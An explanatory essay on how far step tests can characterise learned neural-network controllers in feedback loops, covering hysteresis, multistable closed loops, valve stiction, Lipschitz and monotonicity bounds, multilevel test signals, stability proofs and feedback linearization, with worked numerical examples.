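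The researchers then made a tiny change to one copy of a run and followed the distance between the two copies for 1,000 steps. The copies converged on average in trained networks but moved apart in networks with random weights. When the researchers disturbed only the hidden state, it usually returned quickly to its cycle, but recovery took much longer in two games with many moving opponents or prey.

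The behaviour of the random networks seems to conflict with Lambrechts and colleagues' finding that untrained networks mostly have one stable state. However, Lambrechts and colleagues held the input constant, whereas Li and colleagues let each copy act in its own environment, where different actions lead to different observations. The starting weights may also have differed in size.

The trained networks may have more than one long-term behaviour for the same input, even if small disturbances die out. The GRU unit with U_r = 4, for example, has two stable states, near 0.958 and −0.958. Near either state, a small difference between two copies of the unit shrinks by 42% at every sample, so a test with tiny disturbances would show strong convergence at whichever state the unit occupied. But two copies that start at 0.01 and −0.01 end up 1.92 apart. A disturbance reveals the second state only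 if it is large enough to push the unit across 0.

Li and colleagues' proof that the cycle is unique covers only hidden states inside a region where any two states converge. A network can have several such regions, and another of their experiments suggests that their network did. They recorded the observations from one cycle of a trained GRU, started the network from 100,000 random hidden states, and fed it the recorded observations repeatedly for 1,000 steps from each one. The hidden states settled into many different stable cycles. This resembles a test of the controller alone, with identical inputs and different pasts, and is the closest evidence of multistability in a trained controller.

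A test of the controller alone can show more final behaviours than the closed loop has. The experiment started the network from random states, most of which it might never reach in operation. In most of the cycles, the network's actions also would not have produced the recorded observations, so in a real maze the observations would have changed and the cycle would have broken up. Only a few tight clusters of cycles were consistent with their own inputs.

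None of these studies ramped an input slowly up and down, and a brief literature search found no clear measurement of hysteresis in a trained neural controller. *Minimal Computational Preconditions for Subjective Perspective in Artificial Agents* (2026) reports what it calls directional hysteresis in an agent trained to move between zones with different amounts of noise. Part of the agent's internal state followed a different path when conditions switched from A to B than when they switched from B to A, while the randomness of its actions hardly differed between the two directions. But the recordings cover only 40 steps around each switch, too few to distinguish hysteresis from lag.

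*Information driven self-organization of complex robotic behaviors* (2013) describes a full hysteresis cycle in a simple system chosen as an illustration. The state jumps when a parameter passes a critical value and stays switched after the parameter returns to zero. The search did not cover gait changes in walking robots or controllers designed by simulated evolution, so measurements of hysteresis may exist in those areas.

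*When Regulation Has Memory* (2026) studies an artificial agent with an adaptive gain. It raises and lowers a target, then compares the gain at the same target value on the way up and on the way down. It also computes the area of the resulting loop, with a sign for the direction of travel. For the GRU unit in a very slow ramp, the gap at y = 0 would be 1.92 and the area 2.0. Repeating the ramp at lower speeds would show whether a trained network's gap and area approach zero or level off at a nonzero value.

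### When only the closed loop has two resting states

A loop's final value can also depend on its past when the controller has no memory. For example, suppose the plant is a stirred tank, x′ = −x + u, with time measured in units of its time constant, and the controller is u = 2x, clipped to the range from −1 to 1. Neither has hysteresis when tested alone, because the controller always gives the same action for the same x and the tank has exactly one steady state for each constant u.

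In the closed loop, x = 0 is a resting point, but while x is between −0.5 and 0.5 the equation is x′ = −x + 2x = x, so any deviation from zero grows. Once x passes 0.5, the action stays at 1 and x settles at 1. The loop therefore ends at 1 if x starts slightly above zero, and at −1 if x starts slightly below.

An outside load d, added to the right-hand side, makes this loop behave much like the GRU unit. From x = −1, a load of 0.4 moves the tank to −0.6, and it returns to −1 when the load ends. A load of 0.6 moves it to 1.6, and it settles at 1 when the load ends. This larger load has to last about 3.6 time constants so that x crosses zero before it ends. The switching points are loads of 0.5 and −0.5. The tank's state stores the history here, as the hidden state did in the GRU.

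Griss Salas and King (2026), in *Data-driven discovery and control of multistable nonlinear systems and hysteresis*, give a condition that covers both cases. They write a system as

x′ = f(x)·(x − g(x, u)),

where f is always negative, so that x moves towards the target g. The system rests where x = g, and with a single state variable that resting point is stable exactly when the slope of g in x is less than 1. In the tank loop, g is the clipped rule, with a slope of 2 at zero and 0 at ±1. In the GRU unit, the slope of tanh(2h + y) reaches 1 at the switching point. Griss Salas and King use neural networks for f and g to model multistable plants from data, without having to know the number of stable states beforehand. They then use the model to choose inputs that take the plant from one side of a hysteresis loop to the other.

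The rule u = 2x pushes the tank further in the direction it has already moved, so it is unsuitable for holding a tank at zero. A learned controller can do the same in part of its range, as the ReLU rule does beyond an error of 18, where its action changes sign. If its pump can both fill and drain the tank, the tank recovers from an error of 17, but from an error of 19 the controller drains it until it is empty. The plant can also cause this behavior, as in the reactor of Bloor and colleagues, where the effect of extra heat reverses at the maximum concentration.

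### Valves that stick

Plants can have hysteresis of their own. Bernstein's example is a book slid across a desk and back. Friction dissipates energy however slowly the book moves, so the loop in a plot of position against force still encloses an area. In process control, the usual source of hysteresis is the valve. Static friction, or stiction, holds the valve in place until the difference between its commanded and actual positions is large enough, and then it jumps.

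Siraskar (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control of Valves*, uses a model in which the valve stays put as long as this difference is at most f_S. When the difference is larger, the valve moves towards the command but stops short by f_D, the friction in motion. With f_S = 3 and f_D = 1, in percent of the valve's range, a valve that starts at 50% responds to a series of commands like this:

| Command (%) | 50 | 52 | 54 | 52 | 50 | 49 |
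|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve position (%) | 50 | 50 | 53 | 53 | 53 | 50 |

A command of 52% leaves the valve at 50% when the command is rising and at 53% when it is falling. For each command, the valve can rest anywhere within a range of positions, and waiting longer doesn't move it.

Integral action can make a sticking valve oscillate permanently. Suppose the process needs the valve at 51% and it is stuck at 50%. The error persists, so the command rises past 53% and the valve jumps to about 52%. The error then changes sign, so the command falls below 49%, the valve jumps back to about 50%, and the cycle repeats. Siraskar cites a 2004 estimate that valves cause 30% of oscillation problems in process loops, and a 2002 survey in which they were the main cause of 32% of poorly performing controllers.

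Siraskar trained a network on a simulated valve with stiction and compared it with a PID controller. The network followed the setpoint more closely, but the PID controller was better at rejecting disturbances. If a loop with such a valve gives different final values after steps up and down, the network may not be the cause. Recording both the commands and the valve's actual position would show where the difference arises.

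### Hysteresis on purpose

In some tasks, a controller without hysteresis is dangerous. In *Hysteresis-Based RL*, de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022) trained a network to steer a simulated vehicle around an obstacle straight ahead. Passing on either side was equally good, and the network learned to go left whenever the vehicle was left of the centre line and right whenever it was right of it. With measurement noise of up to 0.1, the vehicle passed safely when it started 0.15 to either side. When it started on the centre line, the noise kept changing which side it appeared to be on, so the steering commands cancelled out and the vehicle hit the obstacle.

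The other example is a point that has to move around a circle to a target. It got stuck on the side opposite the target, where both routes are equally long. The vehicle's network was trained with DQN and the circle's with PPO. The problem doesn't come from poor training, because even a perfect memoryless rule has to switch from left to right somewhere, and near that place arbitrarily small noise can repeatedly reverse its decision.

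The proposed remedy, HyRL, first locates the critical points at which the trained controller's decision reverses. It then divides the possible positions into two regions that overlap around those points, and trains a separate controller for each. The software stores which controller is active and switches only when the measurements leave that controller's region. If the overlap extends 0.2 to each side of the centre line, a vehicle that has begun to go left keeps going left until its measured position is more than 0.2 to the right. Noise of 0.1 can't cause that when the vehicle is on the centre line. In simulation, HyRL removed the failure in both examples.

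The overlap has to be wider than the noise, so the designer needs to know roughly how large the noise can be. But with a wider overlap, the vehicle may pass on the left even though it is now slightly closer to the right. This adds little distance, because the two routes are almost equally long near the centre line.

*Towards Exploiting Geometry and Time for Fast Off-Distribution Adaptation* (2021) applies the same idea to a robot controller that chooses among several previously trained policies. A network scores each policy for the current situation, and the controller keeps its present policy until another scores higher by a set margin. With a margin of 0.1, the controller keeps a policy that scores 0.48 when another scores 0.52, but switches when another scores 0.60. The switch stores only which policy is active, so an engineer can read that value before a step test and restore it before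 the next.

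## What step tests can establish, and what has to be computed or built in

An engineer who has tested a controller on steps of 1, 2 and −1 usually wants to predict its response to untested steps. Superposition lets the engineer do this for a PID controller on a linear plant, but for a neural network, each extension from tested to untested steps requires a separate assumption.

| Extending the result to | Assumption | An earlier counterexample |
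|---|---|---|
| The same step next month | Controller and plant stay the same | The worn pump |
| Sizes between the tested ones | A bound on the slope | A network that responds to a step of 2 but not to 1 or 3 |
| Larger sizes | Amplitude scaling, or a known formula | An action that changes sign at an error of 18 |
| The other direction | Sign symmetry around the operating point | A gain of 0.5 upwards and 0.2 downwards |
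| Steps on two inputs at once | Additivity | The median rule |
| The same step after a different past | A proof of forgetting, and a long enough wait | The GRU unit with two resting states |

These assumptions can't come from the tests, because many rules fit the same results. The rules 0.5e and 0.5e + 3·sin(πe) give the same action at every whole-number error, but at an error of 0.5 they give 0.25 and 3.25. An engineer who knows that the slope never exceeds 2.5 can reject the second rule, because its slope reaches 9.9.

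Most of these assumptions also have to hold for the plant. Even with a provably sign-symmetric controller, the responses to steps up and down can differ if the plant is a tank that drains by gravity.

### How many tests a slope bound requires

Some controllers without memory, such as the three-unit ReLU controller from the section on regions, never change their action by more than 2.5 times the change in the error. At an untested error, the action of such a controller can differ from the nearest test result by up to 2.5 times the distance to that test. An engineer who wants to know the action to within 0.1 for every error from −4 to 4 therefore needs a test within 0.04 of every error. Spacing the tests 0.08 apart from −4 to 4 takes 101 tests.

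With two inputs, the engineer needs a grid of 101 × 101 = 10,201 tests, assuming the bound of 2.5 applies to the larger of the two input changes. With three inputs, the engineer needs more than a million. A computer can evaluate a small network 10,201 times in a moment. On a real tank that takes half an hour to settle and another half hour to return, the same number of tests would take 425 days.

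The bound has to come from the weights or from the way the designer trained the network. For the three-unit controller, adding up the sizes of the weights gives 0.5 + 0.2 + 2 = 2.7. This is close to the true maximum of 2.5, so it raises the number of tests only to 109. In deeper networks, the simplest method multiplies together one such bound for each layer, so the errors multiply too. If the bounds for two layers are each three times too high, the engineer needs about nine times as many tests.

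A slope bound on the controller also gives little information about the loop, and an engineer needs a slope bound for the loop itself to interpolate between step tests on it. In the reactor example from the section on output limits, the controller was −2x, clipped at 1, so its slope never exceeds 2. A constant heat load of 0.49 takes the temperature deviation to 0.49, where it stays. A load of 0.51 causes a runaway, and the deviation reaches 4.81 at time 10. The loads differ by 0.02 and the deviations by 4.32, which is 216 times as much, and the ratio keeps growing.

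### What the formula gives without tests

For a memoryless ReLU network, the line sweep described earlier replaces the 101 tests. The three-unit controller has breakpoints at errors of 0 and 1, so joining its actions at −4, 0, 1 and 4 with straight lines gives its exact action at every error from −4 to 4.

Even with this complete knowledge of the controller, the engineer can't predict how the loop will behave without knowing the plant. Earlier, one unit of action moved the level by one unit, and the loop recovered from every error. Suppose a stronger pump moves the level by six units for each unit of action.

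| Starting error | Next error | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.08 |
| −4 | 0.8 | −1.6 | 0.32 | −0.64 |
| 4 | −44 | 8.8 | −111 | 22 |

The loop still recovers from errors of 0.5 and −4, but an error of 4 now grows without bound. For positive errors, the threshold between recovery and growth is 4/3. This number appears nowhere in the network because it depends on both the network and the pump. A real pump would reach its limits long before the error reached −111, which would change the outcome again.

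### Tests matched to each dependence

Even without a formula or a proof, well-chosen tests can find many of the differences in response. Each kind of test should change one thing and keep the rest fixed.

To check amplitude scaling, an engineer can apply steps of several sizes from the same starting level and divide each response by the size of its step. For the three-unit controller, steps of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 give ratios of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.1. A linear controller would also give the first four results, so the test has to include the largest step the controller will receive in operation. It's best to shuffle the order, because if the sizes only increase, a slow drift in the plant can look like an effect of size.

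Testing for sign symmetry requires pairs of equal steps up and down from the same level. The sum of the two responses is twice the even part of the response, which is the part that keeps its sign when the step is reversed. Running the steps in the order up, down, down, up also cancels a steady drift, because the up steps and the down steps then occur at the same average time.

When a controller has several inputs, the engineer steps each input alone, then steps them in pairs, and compares each joint response with the sum of the separate ones. Each pair needs tests with all four combinations of signs, because a rule like the median can respond to one combination and not to another. Five inputs form ten pairs, so they need 40 joint tests at each step size.

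To look for hysteresis, the engineer raises the input in small stages over its whole range, waiting at each stage until the output settles, then lowers it the same way. If the outputs differ between the way up and the way down, the engineer repeats the staircase with waits twice as long to rule out lag. The range also matters, because a staircase from −0.5 to 0.5 would miss the GRU unit's second resting state, while one from −0.6 to 0.6 would reveal it.

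The last test applies the same step after different histories, such as an hour at rest, a large step up or a large step down. Before each step, the engineer returns the plant to the same state and waits for at least the controller's recovery time, if it has been calculated. If the responses differ, the engineer repeats the tests, resetting everything the controller stores before each step, including its hidden state, running totals, past actions and adjustable gains. If the differences disappear, they came from the controller's memory. If they remain, the likely cause is something in the plant that the sensors don't measure, such as a sticking valve.

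An engineer can save a network's hidden state during normal operation and later restore it exactly, which is an advantage over a physical plant. Saved states are better starting points than random ones because the controller has reached them in operation.

On the tank that needs an hour per test, testing six step sizes in both directions takes 12 hours. A staircase with 16 stages each way takes another 16 hours, and testing four histories with and without a reset takes at least 8. All of these tests fit into a working week if the plant can run day and night. They can reveal a difference in the response, but they can't rule out one at steps between those tested.

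### Why a test signal needs more than two levels

Testing one step at a time is slow, so engineers often apply a long sequence of steps and fit a model to the response. The classic choice is the pseudorandom binary sequence, which switches between two levels at irregular times. According to *Adaptive Control* (2024), it excites a wide range of frequencies, almost like white noise, while its magnitude stays constant. *Yet another introduction to linear dynamical systems control* (2020) points out that a single amplitude is enough to identify a linear system but not a nonlinear one.

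The algebra is short. Suppose a controller follows u = 2e + e² and the test signal switches between e = −1 and e = 1. The square is 1 at both levels, so every recorded action fits u = 2e + 1. The quadratic term shows up only as a constant offset, which an engineer would probably remove before the analysis. For any two levels p and q,

e² = (p + q)·e − p·q

at both of them. If the signal switches between 1 and 3, the square looks like 4e − 3, and the engineer would measure a gain of 6 with no sign of curvature. A straight line fits any two points, however long the sequence is and however irregular its timing.

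A third level reveals the square, since e² at −1, 0 and 1 is 1, 0 and 1. But e³ equals e at all three levels, so a cubic term still looks like ordinary gain. *Random and Pseudorandom Inputs for Volterra Filter Identification* (Nowak and Van Veen, 1994) proves the general rule for models that are sums of products of recent inputs, up to a chosen degree N. Random or pseudorandom sequences can identify every term if and only if they take at least N + 1 different levels. With memory, a two-level signal can reveal some quadratic effects, because the product of the present and previous inputs varies between 1 and −1, even though the square of a single input stays constant.

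ReLU and tanh networks are not polynomials, so no number of levels is sufficient for them in this sense. Nowak and Van Veen also found that high-degree models become very sensitive to small errors in the data, so raising the degree of the fitted model helps only up to a point.

A linear fit to a nonlinear controller also depends on the test signal. Wong, Schoukens and Godfrey, in *Experimental Verification of Best Linear Approximation of a Wiener System*, note that the best linear approximation changes with the signal's statistics. For the rule u = e³, the fitted gain is 1 for a signal that switches between −1 and 1, but 3 for Gaussian noise with the same variance, because the noise's occasional large values count heavily in the fit.

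Barker, Rivera and colleagues (2019), in *Perturbation Signal Design*, describe how to construct binary and multilevel signals. A common variant keeps the irregular timing of the binary sequence but gives each pulse its own height. *Nonlinear Model Predictive Control of A Gasoline HCCI Engine* (2015) used this variant on a real engine running at 1,800 revolutions a minute. The signal changed the setpoints for engine load and combustion timing, and an existing feedback controller chose the fuel and valve commands. The experiment collected data for a model of the engine, but the same arrangement would suit a test of a learned controller in its loop. According to the paper, no signal is guaranteed to excite a nonlinear system fully.

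*A Bird's Eye View of Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) adds that the large variations a nonlinear model requires can make the test long. But the test signal can contain fewer frequencies, because a nonlinear system turns a single sine wave into a mixture of them.

### What a stability proof adds

A proof can cover infinitely many steps at once, but only for the property it proves. A common aim is to prove that the loop returns to its resting point from every state in some region.

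In *Robust Stability of Neural Network-controlled Nonlinear Systems with Parametric Variability*, Talukder and Kumar (2021) use a controller that adds a network to a linear feedback. They start by calculating how steep the network can be, for a given plant model, before it could destabilise the loop. For example, if the reactor model x′ = x + u is controlled by u = −2x + n(x), where n is the network and n(0) = 0, the loop is x′ = −x + n(x). If the slope of n stays below 1 in size, n(x) is always smaller than x in size, so every deviation shrinks. With a linear feedback of −4x, the slope could be anything below 3 in size.

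The method also gives a set of starting states from which the loop never leaves a safe range specified by the engineer, even if the plant's parameters vary within known limits. The training algorithm then searches for the best network that satisfies the slope bound. This bound guarantees stability and also limits how far the network's action can change between tested inputs. However, the designer needs a model of the plant, and the bound rules out steeper networks that might perform better. The proof also assumes that the resting point doesn't move when the parameters change, so it wouldn't apply to the worn pump.

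Recurrent networks are harder to analyse. Hilgert and Schwung (2025), in *Stability Analysis of Soft Sensor-Based Control Systems*, use a Lur'e-Postnikov method, which separates the loop into a linear part and a set of simple curves, such as tanh, whose slopes have known limits. A computer then searches for an energy-like quantity that falls at every sample whatever the state. If one exists, the loop returns to its resting state from every starting state, so it can't have a second resting state for the same input.

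A GRU's gates don't fit this method because they multiply two changing signals. Hilgert and Schwung therefore designed a recurrent network without gates, which mixes its old and new states in fixed, learned proportions. On a standard task, predicting the remaining life of jet engines, it was only slightly less accurate than a GRU, with an average error of 20.7 compared with 19.4. An LSTM's average error was 21.2.

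In Hilgert and Schwung's example, a network with three hidden units estimates one output of a linearised boiler model, and a separate proportional-integral controller with output limits uses the estimate. They suggest replacing that controller with a learned one in future work. The calculation grows with the square of the number of hidden units, so it may be impractical for a large network.

The boiler result is borderline at best, because the theorem's strict condition can't hold exactly for this loop. The theorem covers every curve between zero and a certain slope, including a controller output that is always zero. With that output, a running total inside the controller could stay at any value forever, which violates the strict condition. The solver accepted the condition within a tolerance of 0.00001.

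Even a flawless proof of this kind would leave much to learn from tests. For example, when the pump was weaker, the loop with the three-unit controller recovered from every error but overshot only after large positive ones.

### Staying close to a linear loop

A bound on how far the neural-network loop can deviate from a linear loop gives more information about step responses. In *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach*, Zenati, Aouf and colleagues (2023) choose a linear loop that behaves as they want and train a network to make the real plant follow it. They then calculate how far apart the two loops can drift if they start in the same state and receive the same setpoints.

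Write y for the output of the loop with the network, ŷ for the output of the linear loop, and ‖y‖ for the square root of the integral of y² over the run. The calculation gives a number γ such that

‖y − ŷ‖ ≤ γ·√(‖y‖² + ‖ŷ‖²), and therefore ‖y − ŷ‖ < 2γ/(1 − γ)·‖ŷ‖.

For a simulated robot arm, γ was 0.0567, so the difference was less than 12% of the linear response. In two simulated runs, the ratio bounded by γ peaked at about 0.045 and 0.051, so the bound was fairly tight.

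With a bound like this, superposition holds approximately. If an engineer doubles the recorded response to a step of 1 to predict the response to a step of 2, the prediction can be off by at most 24%, because each actual response is within 12% of the linear one. The same limit applies to predicting a step down by reversing a step up. Predicting directly from the linear model lowers the limit to 12%, because only one of the two errors then counts. These figures apply only to steps that end, since ‖y‖ grows without limit if the output never returns to zero.

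The bound covers angles of up to 90 degrees either way, and it limits the error taken over the whole run, so a short spike could be much larger than 12%. Zenati and colleagues also derived a condition that limits the largest error at any moment, but the software they used couldn't evaluate it. They say the network's own error in the arm's torque is at most 0.2. If that error doesn't shrink with the setpoint, it matters far more for a step of 0.1 radians than for a step of 1 radian, and a relative bound would fail for small steps.

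The second test was a simulated Mars landing with a network of three hidden layers, trained to follow a linear version of the Apollo guidance system. The bounds were 9.88%, 19.92% and 15.81% for the three position coordinates and 1.19%, 2.44% and 1.58% for the velocities. The published results include one successful and one failed landing, both within the bounds. A controller can stay within its bounds and still fail if the task requires more precision than they guarantee. Here the first coordinate starts 5.6 km from the landing site, so 9.88% of the trajectory can amount to hundreds of metres.

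### Cancelling the plant's nonlinearity

Designers can also build the loop so that its responses differ less in the first place. Feedback linearization does this with a model of the plant. If the next output is y⁺ = f(y) + g(y)·u, the controller chooses

u = (v − f(y))/g(y),

which makes the next output equal to v. With v = 0.7y + 0.3r, where r is the setpoint, the gap to the setpoint shrinks by 30% at every sample, whatever its size or direction.

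For a tank whose outflow is the square root of its level, sampled ten times per unit of time, the model is y⁺ = y − 0.1√y + 0.1u, and the controller becomes u = √y + 3(r − y). Tested alone, this controller violates amplitude scaling because of its square root term, but that term cancels the one in the model and makes the loop linear, which a linear controller could not do.

The pump's limits restrict the benefit. At a level of 4, a setpoint step of 1 needs an inflow of 5. If the pump can deliver at most 10, the response scales exactly with step size for upward steps of up to 2.67. A step of −1 would need an inflow of −1, which the pump can't deliver, so the limit for downward steps is −0.67.

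*Neural Stabilization/Excitation Control of a High-Order Power System by Adaptive Feedback Linearization* (Fregene and Kennedy, 2000) applied the method to a simulated generator connected to a large power grid. Two networks, each with five hidden tanh units, learned f and g from 10,000 samples. The controller regulated the voltage at the generator's terminals by setting the voltage of its field winding. All values are fractions of a rated voltage.

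In Fregene and Kennedy's tests, a step of 0.1 produced similar responses from starting voltages of 1.14 and 2.0. They then raised the setpoint from 1 to 2 and dropped it to 0.5 two seconds later, and they report similar dynamics for these large steps too. They judged the similarity from plots and gave no numbers for it, so they could have missed modest differences in overshoot or settling time.

The method has several limitations. The controller divides by the learned g, so g must never reach zero. The controller must also be able to invert the plant's behaviour safely, because otherwise the cancelling action grows without limit. Errors in the learned model leave some nonlinearity behind. One version was designed to respond like a simple first-order system, but its simulated response clearly differed from that of such a system.

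The networks also adjust their weights during operation whenever the prediction error exceeds 0.01. This helps if the plant changes. When Fregene and Kennedy halved the generator's inertia, the voltage followed its setpoint almost as before. But the controller may have changed slightly by the time the same step is repeated, so a design that reduces the response's dependence on step size can add a dependence on history. Fregene and Kennedy had no proof that the weights converge or that the loop is stable.

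### PID inside the policy, and networks added to a controller

In the reactor study by Bloor and colleagues, a network adjusts the gains of a PID controller. The controller calculates a change in the action rather than the action itself, so the action doesn't jump when the gains change suddenly. On a test that included one setpoint below the training range, this controller scored −1.33, compared with −1.77 for a PID controller with fixed gains and −2.08 for an ordinary network (higher is better).

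A PID layer makes responses to different steps similar only if its gains can't vary much. Suppose the designer fixes the integral and derivative times and limits the proportional gain to between 2 and 3. The first action after a step of 2 is then between 1.33 and 3 times the first action after a step of 1, whereas a linear controller would give exactly 2. In the reactor, the gain for the concentration loop could range from −5 to 25, so the limits didn't fix the sign of the response. Narrow limits wouldn't have suited this reactor, because it needs very different gains at different setpoints.

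In *Boosting the transient performance of reference tracking controllers with neural networks*, Kirsch, Massai and Ferrari-Trecate (2025) add a network's output to that of an existing controller. They guarantee that the network's contribution dies away, so the loop still reaches every setpoint the existing controller could reach. The size and direction of the step then don't affect the final value, though they can affect the path to it.

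The network receives an estimate of outside disturbances, which the software calculates by comparing the plant with a model. In the suggested form, the network's output is multiplied by a factor that depends only on this estimate and fades as the disturbances do. The starting state counts as a disturbance, so the same setpoint step can get a different response soon after start-up than it does hours later, when the old controller acts almost alone.

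When the model is wrong, the guarantee holds only if the network's incremental gain is low enough. Incremental gain is the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it. If the model error has an incremental gain of 0.1 and the plant has an incremental gain of 4, the network's must stay below 1/(0.1 × (4 + 1)) = 2.

### Controllers that never reverse

A weaker requirement is that the controller be monotone, meaning that its action never falls when the error rises. This suits tasks where the right direction of action is obvious. For example, the frequency of a power grid drops when demand exceeds generation, and a controller that supplies more power the further the frequency drops is monotone. So is a voltage controller that always supplies more support when the voltage is lower.

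A simple model shows why this helps. Let x be the frequency's deviation from its target, and let it follow x′ = −x − u(x) + d, where d is a sudden surplus or shortage of power and u is the controller's corrective action. If u is continuous and never falls as x rises, the right-hand side always falls as x rises and crosses zero exactly once. Each d therefore has a single resting frequency, and the loop settles there from every starting point. Delays can undo this result, because a controller whose u is steep may oscillate when it acts on old measurements.

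Monotonicity also makes tests more informative. If steps of 1 and 2 give actions of 3 and 5, every step in between must give an action between 3 and 5, even if no bound on the slope is known. The three-unit controller is monotone, and its action rises by 8.8 between errors of −4 and 4. An engineer needs at most 45 well-placed tests, instead of 101, to know the action to within 0.1 everywhere in that range, though finding the right places takes some extra tests.

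For a ReLU network with a single input and one hidden layer, a designer can enforce monotonicity by keeping the slope of every piece at zero or above. This excludes the earlier rule whose action changes sign at an error of 18. But a monotone controller can still respond much more strongly to large steps than to small ones, or to steps up than to steps down. It is also the wrong choice for the reactor of Bloor and colleagues, where the correct direction of action can reverse.

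### Is modest testing enough in practice?

Many practitioners would say that most of this effort is unnecessary and that a few tests within the normal range should be enough. They would argue that a plant normally runs near one setpoint, so most of the steps that could reveal a controller's faults never occur, and that a simple fallback controller takes over if something does go wrong.

Bloor and colleagues note that processes have often run around a known setpoint, in a nearly linear region. A smaller range also takes far fewer tests to cover. Between errors of 0 and 1, the three-unit controller's slope is 0.5, so tests 0.4 apart give its action to within 0.1. Four tests cover that range, and 16 cover a similar range on two inputs. Restricting the range can also make memory easier to manage, since *System Identification in a Real World* notes that some nonlinear feedback systems have fading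 memory as long as their inputs stay within a restricted range.

However, the range has to be enforced. Software can reject a setpoint outside the limits, and a filter can spread a large setpoint change over time, but neither prevents a sudden heat load, a failed sensor or an unusual start-up, which is when a controller is most likely to encounter a large step. A calculation like Talukder and Kumar's can show which starting states keep the loop inside its range, which is much stronger evidence than a record of the loop never having left it.

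The fallback controller also needs testing in the states where it would take over. In the unstable reactor, full cooling can overcome a heat load of 0.4 only while the temperature deviation is below 0.6. If the software switches controllers at 0.65, the fallback can't bring the temperature back down, however well it performs near the setpoint. If the switch happens at 0.5, it can, provided it applies full cooling at once and isn't delayed by a running total carried over from earlier.

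A familiar controller isn't automatically safe either. At the high setpoint where the learned controller of Bloor and colleagues went unstable and scored −4.04, the PID controller with fixed gains also went unstable and scored −6.81, so switching to it would have made matters worse.

The practitioner's argument is therefore sound for a plant like the water tank, which is stable without control and changes slowly enough for an operator to intervene. For such a plant, it is reasonable to test a few steps of increasing size in both directions, check the fallback and set hard limits on the setpoint. For a plant that can run away, the same few tests are enough only if someone has also calculated the states from which the fallback can recover, and the system switches to the fallback while the plant is still in one of them.
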